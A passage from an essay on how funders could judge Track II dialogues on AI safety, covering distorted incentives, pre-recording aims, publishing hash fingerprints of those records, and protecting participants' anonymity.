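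Traces become less reliable if funders reward organisers for them. Suppose 20 of 100 dialogues are useful, and organisers learn to produce convincing traces, so that half of the useful dialogues and half of the useless ones now have them. Ten of the 50 dialogues with traces would be useful. That is 20%, the same share as among all 100, so a trace would not help identify the useful ones.

Pressure for visible results also changes the meetings. A group that needs a joint statement by the last afternoon will spend hours on wording and may avoid subjects on which it expects to disagree. Counting recommendations would also be a poor test of substance, because some recommendations benefit the people who organise the dialogues. One in the October 2025 agreement was to preserve and increase the number of Track II dialogues.

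### Recording aims in advance

Funders could reduce both problems by asking organisers to write down what they hope to achieve before each meeting and judging the results later. A two-page record would be enough if it included:

- the decision they want to influence and the office that would make it
- how likely they think the desired outcome is with the meeting, and how likely without it
- the date by which they expect a result
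- what would persuade them to change the dialogue or end it.

After a dialogue, organisers could add the dates of any briefings, the offices that received them, and the ideas that participants rejected. Funders should not cut a grant merely because a dialogue missed an aim, or organisers will choose aims they are certain to meet.

The October 2025 agreement partly works as such a record because it is public and dated. The delegates wanted official AI safety talks that focused on testing methods. About seven months later, the two governments agreed to a dialogue, and Bessent then put testing on his agenda for it. But the delegates didn't record how likely they thought official talks already were. Trump and Xi were meeting in South Korea on the last day of the delegates' dialogue, so better relations were already a reasonable guess.

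Most records would have to stay private for some years, but organisers could immediately publish a digital fingerprint of each one. This is a short code calculated from the text, and changing even a comma changes the code. When the organisers release a record, anyone can use its code to confirm that they haven't altered it. Organisers could still cheat by fingerprinting several contradictory predictions and releasing only the successful one, so funders should number the records and require organisers to release all of them eventually.

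The records should leave out the names of people who shared sensitive views, because a leak could put a Chinese participant in serious danger. An independent reviewer could interview participants and officials separately, then tell the funder, without revealing who said what, whether their accounts agree.

Recording aims in advance would make it harder for organisers to claim credit after the fact, but it wouldn't reveal small effects. Suppose organisers across several dialogues set 20 aims, and the meetings raise each one's chance of success from 50% to 60%. They would expect 12 successes instead of ten, a difference that luck alone could easily produce. If they claimed to have raised the chance from 10% to 60%, they would expect 12 successes instead of two, and a funder could tell fairly quickly whether the claim was wrong.
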